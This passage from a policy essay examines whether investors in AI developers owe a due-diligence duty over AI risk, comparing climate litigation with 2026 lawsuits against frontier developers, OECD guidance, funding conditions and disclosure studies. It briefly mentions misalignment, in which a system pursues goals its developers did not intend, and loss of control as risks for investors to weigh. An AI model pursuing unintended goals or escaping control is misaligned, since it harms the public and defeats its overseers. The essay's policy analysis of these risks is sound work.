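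Claimants in an AI case could avoid Milieudefensie's trouble with percentages by asking the court to require a process, such as risk assessments or conditions on new funding. They would still need to show that the order would help the people they represent, and they would face a version of ING's argument about greener loan books. An investor could obey an order to sell its shares in an AI company, for instance, without making any model safer.

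### What the AI lawsuits ask for

The most ambitious AI case so far concerns developers. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models.

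The complaint uses company leaders' own warnings against them, much as the Paris judges used TotalEnergies' published statements. It quotes Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But a ban on further development is a far more drastic remedy than any the climate claimants have won. The Paris judges refused even to order a halt to new oil and gas projects.

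The suit treats finance narrowly. Google owns more than an eighth of Anthropic, but the nonprofits sue it as a developer of its own models. Amazon, which has a larger stake in Anthropic, is not a defendant.

Other suits seek conditions rather than a complete stop. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October to prevent the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. According to Claims Journal, an OpenAI spokesperson said after Florida's filing that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards.

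These cases could affect financiers even though no financier is a defendant. If a court found it unlawful to develop a certain type of model without safeguards, an investor that kept funding that work could no longer say it was supporting a legal business. If the developers won, it would be hard to fault investors for funding something a court had allowed.

### Guidance that already covers investors

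The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) already covers those who finance AI. It applies the OECD's six due diligence steps to companies that supply, develop or use AI. Financial institutions, venture capital funds and other providers of capital are listed among the "suppliers of AI inputs", together with cloud companies and chip makers. Under the guidance, all of them should look for harm that they might cause, contribute to or be directly linked to.

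A complaint to a national contact point about an AI investor could cite AI-specific guidance that explicitly mentions investors, whereas the campaigners who complained about ING in 2017 had only general provisions to cite.

The guidance gives less detail about the danger itself. Most of its examples concern companies that develop and run AI systems, although some are for investors. OECD Watch, which took part in the consultations, writes in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it is disappointed the final text does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI. An investor could carefully apply the six steps to discrimination and privacy but hardly consider loss of control.

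The United Nations takes a similar approach through its human rights office's B-Tech project, which explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies and their investors. Neither organisation has proposed a limit on AI risk that could serve the same purpose as the Paris temperature goals.

### What could a duty of process require?

The investor with $2 billion in one developer would start with a risk map, listing all its holdings in companies that train frontier models, identified by training compute. For each company, it would record which dangerous capabilities the company expects its next models to have, what safeguards the company has promised and who checks them. The investor could rank the risks by severity without knowing their exact probability, and human extinction has the highest possible severity under all of the UN's criteria.

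Conditions on funding would probably do more. The investor could pay its $2 billion in four instalments of $500 million. Before each one, the developer would have to show the results of outside safety tests on its latest model and report any serious incident. If it failed to do either, the investor would delay the payment.

Financiers can't easily dismiss such terms as impractical, because they already use comparable ones for commercial purposes. Google's funding depends on revenue, and Amazon's on computing capacity. Broadcom's notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A lender could similarly raise its rate if a developer broke a safety promise. The hard part would be writing a safety condition as precise as a revenue target, and a badly written one might reward the developer for passing easy tests.

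Disclosure is the one measure for which researchers have drawn the climate comparison in detail. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded several leading developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange at the time, so it provides little evidence about the companies that discuss the danger most.

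Saeri and colleagues think AI disclosure is now where climate disclosure once was. Companies first reported voluntarily and inconsistently, a common framework followed in 2017, and some governments then made reporting compulsory. After Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite.

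That is encouraging evidence for disclosure in general, but it may not carry over to AI. A company that publishes its emissions in tonnes can compare itself with rivals and with its own past, whereas a paragraph about misalignment can be repeated every year. Saeri and colleagues partly address this by proposing that companies report on a standard set of risks and state which measures deal with each one.

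Investors already receive long lists of risks, but mostly risks to their own money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to the public. Commercial due diligence covers the first kind of risk, and due diligence meant to protect other people covers the second. The two can differ sharply for AI, because a shareholder can lose no more than the price of its shares, however many people a catastrophe kills.

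Joint engagement could help shareholders who have little influence alone. A hundred pension funds could ask a developer for the same test results in the same format. Together they still could not outvote Anthropic's founders, but the company might want to sell more shares one day, which could give it a reason to cooperate. The main risk is antitrust law, which was also a problem for the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, which may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Investors would face less antitrust risk if they jointly asked for information than if they jointly refused to fund any developer that did not slow down.

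### Objections to a financier's duty

Due diligence has always covered potential harm, and waiting for proof makes less sense when the harm is irreversible. Compensation afterwards would also be of little use. Anthropic itself warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An investor could still object that the law should not impose costs on it because of a catastrophe that may never happen. This objection is stronger against expensive measures. If the added chance of a catastrophe is 0.001%, asking for test results still seems reasonable, but selling a profitable holding might not.

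If careful investors withdrew, less scrupulous ones would very likely replace them as buyers of listed shares. Anthropic's public offering alone was due to raise $81.3 billion, so losing a single $2 billion investor would make little difference. Computing power on the scale of Amazon's and Google's contracts is much harder to replace, since few companies could supply it. The evidence from coal suggests that withdrawal works best when few other sources of money remain. No comparable study exists for AI, and a developer that lost its computing power might fall behind a rival with weaker safeguards. That possibility favours setting conditions over withdrawing.

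A less familiar objection is that investors might use more influence badly. Climate campaigners assume that a bank with leverage over an oil company can make it cleaner. Anthropic, however, limits its shareholders' power partly for safety, and many of them might press for faster releases if they gained more votes. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it created the trust that elects most of its board to help balance profit against its public purpose, and that the trustees have no financial interest in the outcome.

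This is a good reason not to treat a weak vote in itself as a failure of due diligence. But it assumes the trustees and founders will use their power well, and the structure gives outsiders few ways to correct them if they don't. An investor can leave control with the trust and still ask for evidence that the trust is doing its job.

Financiers will also argue, as Shell and ING have, that legislators should decide. That argument failed for Shell but succeeded for Mercedes, which had complied with rules aimed at the specific danger at issue. The outcome for AI may therefore depend on how much legislators regulate it. Claims Journal notes that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale, which leaves more room for a duty based on general law. If a legislature set detailed safety rules for frontier models, an investor in a developer that followed them would have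 a much better defence.
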